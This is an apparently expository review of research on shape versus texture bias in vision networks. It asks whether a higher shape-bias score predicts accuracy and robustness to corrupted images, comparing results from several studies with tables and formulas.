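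Studies of three-dimensional objects can avoid the problem more completely. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* tested people and two networks on recognising objects drawn as clouds of points, which have no surface texture to compete with the shape. Under standard conditions, both networks were about as accurate as people. The researchers then removed points, turned the objects upside down or disturbed their local geometry.

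The Point Transformer's performance declined gradually as the points became sparser or the local geometry changed, much as people's did, while DGCNN, a convolutional network, failed abruptly. Both networks could handle ordinary point clouds, so neither unfamiliarity with point clouds nor texture can explain the difference. The paper attributes DGCNN's brittleness to its reliance on local geometry. The comparison included only one network of each kind, so it is uncertain how far this applies to convolutional networks in general.

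## Whether the score predicts accuracy and robustness

The title of the 2019 study ends with "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". If this is true, engineers could improve a network by raising its shape-bias score. Geirhos and colleagues based the claim on versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet (the copy with the textures of paintings), or on both.

### The evidence from stylised training

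They compared the networks on three measures. One is top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for which the network scores the right class highest.

The second measure, mAP50, comes from object detection, in which a program draws a rectangle around each object in a photograph and names the object. A rectangle counts as correct if its label is right and the area it shares with a hand-drawn rectangle is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. As the program accepts less certain rectangles, it finds more objects but also makes more false detections. Average precision summarises the share of correct rectangles over this range, and mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all kinds of object.

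The third measure uses ImageNet-C, a set of validation photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each kind of damage *c*, researchers add up the network's error rates *E* over the strengths *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$CE_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. A value of 76.7 means the network makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that 76.7% of its answers are wrong.

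The table adds each network's shape bias. The values for the last two networks come from Kim and colleagues, who tested them later.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy | Detection (mAP50) | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 37% | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 23% | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

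The network in the last row had the best accuracy and detection score, but its shape bias was almost the same as the ordinary network's. The network with by far the highest shape bias lost 16 points of accuracy, detected objects no better than the ordinary network, and had a slightly higher corruption error.

The gain in accuracy is also small, at 0.59 points or about 295 photographs. The network that achieved it had much more training than the ordinary one. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then was trained for 45 passes through both collections and another 60 through ImageNet alone. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained for just as long would be the right comparison.

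The corruption errors understate the support for the claim about robustness, because they are also higher for networks that do badly on undamaged photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, report plain accuracy on corrupted photographs for the same four networks. Dividing this by accuracy on the originals shows that the ordinary network keeps 54% of its accuracy, the one trained only on stylised images 66%, the one trained on both 63%, and the one that returned to ImageNet 57%. Ranking the networks by shape bias gives the same order.

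Geirhos and colleagues explain the robustness by arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort textures but leave an object's shape relatively stable. Their results for blur fit this explanation poorly. A network that relies on outlines should cope well with blur, because most outlines remain visible. But the network trained only on stylised images did worse than the ordinary one. Its error on defocus blur was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that training on the paintings made it rely on sharp edges.

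### Edge maps instead of paintings

Stylising a photograph changes its colours, contrast and fine detail as well as making its texture useless for classification. A network trained on stylised images may become robust because the images are so varied. In that case, stylised training would cause both the shape bias and the robustness, and raising shape bias in some other way would not improve robustness.

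Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* with edge maps, which show an object's contours as white lines on black. Edge maps encourage a network to use shape without adding painted styles. The researchers also made stylised edge maps, and images that blended these half and half with the original photographs.

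The researchers used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. All the networks trained on ordinary photographs at some stage and reached about 87% accuracy on them. The conflict test used 100 images from the 2019 set whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes. In the table, shape bias is calculated from the researchers' counts, and the last column gives plain accuracy averaged over 15 kinds of image damage.

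| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of stylised edge maps and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

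Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. Adding painted styles raised that accuracy by 13 points when the training images were photographs and by 10 points when they were edge maps. The most robust network was trained on the blend, and it gave fewer shape answers than any other network with additional training images.

Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, so they describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses this order, because the edge-map network also gave more texture answers. By both measures, the edge-map network was more shape-biased than the network trained only on photographs, but it was still less robust.

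They repeated the experiment with 200 classes and with other architectures, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. In all six versions, training on edge maps and then on stylised photographs produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs alone, but accuracy on corrupted photographs was 2.6 to 6.1 points lower.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. The experiment shows that giving more shape answers is not enough to make a network robust. It's weaker evidence that shape contributes nothing, because training on edge maps may have taught the networks to use shape in a particularly fragile way, relying on thin contours that noise and blur easily damage.

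Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already have many of the filters they need to recognise damaged images. The researchers froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and retrained only the values that scale and shift the filters' responses, using photographs with one kind of damage at a time. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur and from 67% to 81% on frost. Doing the same with stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Changing the weight of existing filters can therefore considerably change both robustness and shape bias. This isn't a practical way to prepare for unknown damage, since the network trains on the damage it will face.

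### When texture is the more reliable cue

In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) asked whether shape is the better cue for every kind of object and every kind of image damage. They selected 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet. They trained some ResNet-50s only on edge maps and similar images that emphasise contours, and others only on photographs cut into small squares and shuffled.

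The more useful cue depended on the category. Networks trained on all 128 classes reached 68% accuracy with shape and 75% with texture for animals, compared with 72% with shape and 64% with texture for artefacts. When the researchers damaged the test images, texture was still slightly better for animals (26% to 24%), and shape was clearly better for artefacts (33% to 20%). Using texture should therefore help a network that has to identify many animals, as ImageNet classifiers do.

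To compare kinds of damage, Qiu and colleagues trained two more networks, replacing about half of the photographs with contour images for one and with shuffled images for the other. They call the first network shape-biased and the second texture-biased. These are some of their results:

| Damage | Shape-biased network | Texture-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | 45.6% | 41.3% |
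| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |

The texture-biased network did better on elastic distortion and on all four kinds of blur, though the difference for defocus blur is negligible. Qiu and colleagues say this is because blurring and bending an image change its shape more than its texture. That is plausible for bending but less so for blur, which also removes texture. The shape-biased network may have done worse because it had learned from sharp contours, much as the one trained on stylised images had learned from sharp-edged paintings. Qiu and colleagues also mention that the damaged images may look more like the texture-biased network's training images.

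They found a similar pattern with AugMix, a method that trains networks on randomly altered photographs. They made one version with only colour changes, which they expected to encourage networks to use shape, and another with only shifts, rotations and similar changes, which they expected to encourage networks to use texture. The colour version averaged 58.1% on damaged images and the other version 55.4%, though the latter again did better on blur and elastic distortion. AugMix with both types of change averaged 61.5%, so varied training may improve a network's overall robustness more than favouring either cue does.

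Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tried a wider range of alterations. They trained 39 ResNet-50s on images from 100 ImageNet classes, altering the images differently for each network, and tested them on the 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021. Networks with higher shape bias usually did better on images with a changed style, such as sketches, but worse on images with noise, blur and similar damage.

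Part of the improvement on style follows from how the test works. One of the five style sets is the cue-conflict set itself, where the 2021 benchmark counts the shape category as correct, so a network that gives more shape answers automatically scores higher on it. The decline on damaged images is more informative. It differs from the result of Qiu and colleagues, whose shape-biased network was more robust on average. Evidently, two networks can both become more shape-biased while one gains robustness and the other loses it, depending on how they were trained.

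### Forty-eight ResNet-50s

Gavrikov and Keuper examined whether shape bias is related to performance across many training methods. They collected 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 design, all trained on ImageNet without other photographs. The shared design removes differences in architecture, which had complicated earlier comparisons. They also ran every test on one computer system with the same image preparation, because they had found that some published results used different preparation and could not be compared.

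They used four groups of tests:

- Ordinary photographs, from ImageNet's validation set and two revised versions of it.
- Difficult photographs, some with artificial damage and others that are naturally hard to classify.
- Pictures in other styles, including sketches, cartoons and stylised photographs.
- Adversarial attacks, the kind of tiny alteration used in adversarial training, here limited to half a step per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

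Gavrikov and Keuper measured the relation with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If *d* is the difference between a network's rank on shape bias and its rank on accuracy, and *n* is the number of networks, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The value is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Gavrikov and Keuper found these correlations between shape bias and accuracy, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant:

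| Test | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Difficult photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | – |
| Other styles | – | – | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.47 | – | – |

Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, the opposite of what the 2019 title suggests. Shape bias correlates positively with robustness to adversarial attacks across all the networks, but not within either the adversarially trained group or the group without that training. The overall correlation comes mainly from the difference between the groups, since adversarially trained networks tend to have a high shape bias and are the only ones trained to resist such attacks.

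*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) suggests how adversarial training could produce both shape bias and robustness. Such training makes a network more shape-biased and also smooths its filters, which then block noise in individual pixels. The smoother filters could protect the network directly, whether or not it follows shape when the cues conflict.

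A rank correlation misses trends that change direction, so a dash doesn't always mean there is no relation. Among the adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack and accuracy on other styles both peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. These 15 networks also came from a single series with nearly identical training, so they provide less independent evidence than 15 unrelated networks would.

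Networks with similar shape bias can differ widely in robustness. One network trained on heavily altered photographs had a shape bias of 52% and correctly classified 59.5% of ImageNet-C's corrupted photographs, the best result of the 48 networks. An adversarially trained network with a shape bias of 54% correctly classified only 37.5%.

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias alone cannot explain how well a network performs on new images. They found a negative correlation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy, but this doesn't establish that texture bias makes networks accurate. The most accurate networks used modern training recipes that differ from the basic one in several ways, including longer training and blended photographs. Any of these changes could improve accuracy by some means other than texture bias.

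### Opposite correlations with accuracy

Kim and colleagues found the same negative relation among 32 ResNet-50s, most of which also appear in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection. But when they compared different architectures with similar training, more accurate networks tended to have a higher shape bias on the 2019 images. They call these findings contradictory and blame the images and the score.

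Both findings can be true because they involve different changes to a model. Adversarial training can raise a ResNet-50's shape bias while lowering its accuracy, and replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 can raise both. Kim and colleagues report that this replacement raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.3% and shape bias from 24% to 29%. Neither correlation shows what would happen if an engineer changed only a model's preference for shape or texture.

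Kim and colleagues found a positive relation between shape preference and accuracy in both comparisons when they used REFINED-BIAS, their benchmark of separate shape and texture images with a rank-based score. They conclude that shape preference contributes more to performance than texture preference does, and that the new benchmark resolves the contradiction.

The result for the ResNet-50s depends heavily on whether adversarially trained networks are included. Kim and colleagues' published scores give a correlation of about 0.55 between shape preference and accuracy across all 32 networks. Without the 12 adversarially trained networks, the correlation is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 20 networks. The adversarially trained networks have lower accuracy and, on average, a lower shape preference on the new images, so including them produces the positive correlation.

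A different problem with comparing architectures is that the same design feature can affect both shape recognition and accuracy. The CNNs range from BagNet-9, whose units each draw on a small patch, to ResNet-152, whose units could in principle draw on the whole image. The small patches make BagNet-9 both bad at recognising shapes and less accurate on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the size of the area a unit can draw on and sensitivity to shape, but acknowledge that such correlations do not strictly imply causation. Deeper networks also differ in how many filters they have and how they combine the filters' responses, so their accuracy may improve for reasons unrelated to shape.

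Agreement between the two comparisons is also weak evidence that the new benchmark is more reliable. Kim and colleagues treat the link between shape bias and accuracy as a valuable insight from the 2019 study, and they expect a good benchmark to reproduce it. For instance, when they tested networks with rounded numbers, shape bias on the old score rose as accuracy fell, and they counted this against the score. This reasoning assumes that the link exists, so it can't be evidence for the link.

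The results are simpler when sensitivity to each cue is reported separately. The more accurate ResNet-50s were generally better at recognising both the shape images and the texture images. One would expect this even if neither ability caused the higher accuracy, because a network that recognises more photographs will probably also recognise more of their contours and surfaces. To find out whether cue preference itself affects accuracy, researchers would need to change that preference in several independent ways, keep the architecture and amount of training the same, and check whether accuracy changes in the same direction each time.
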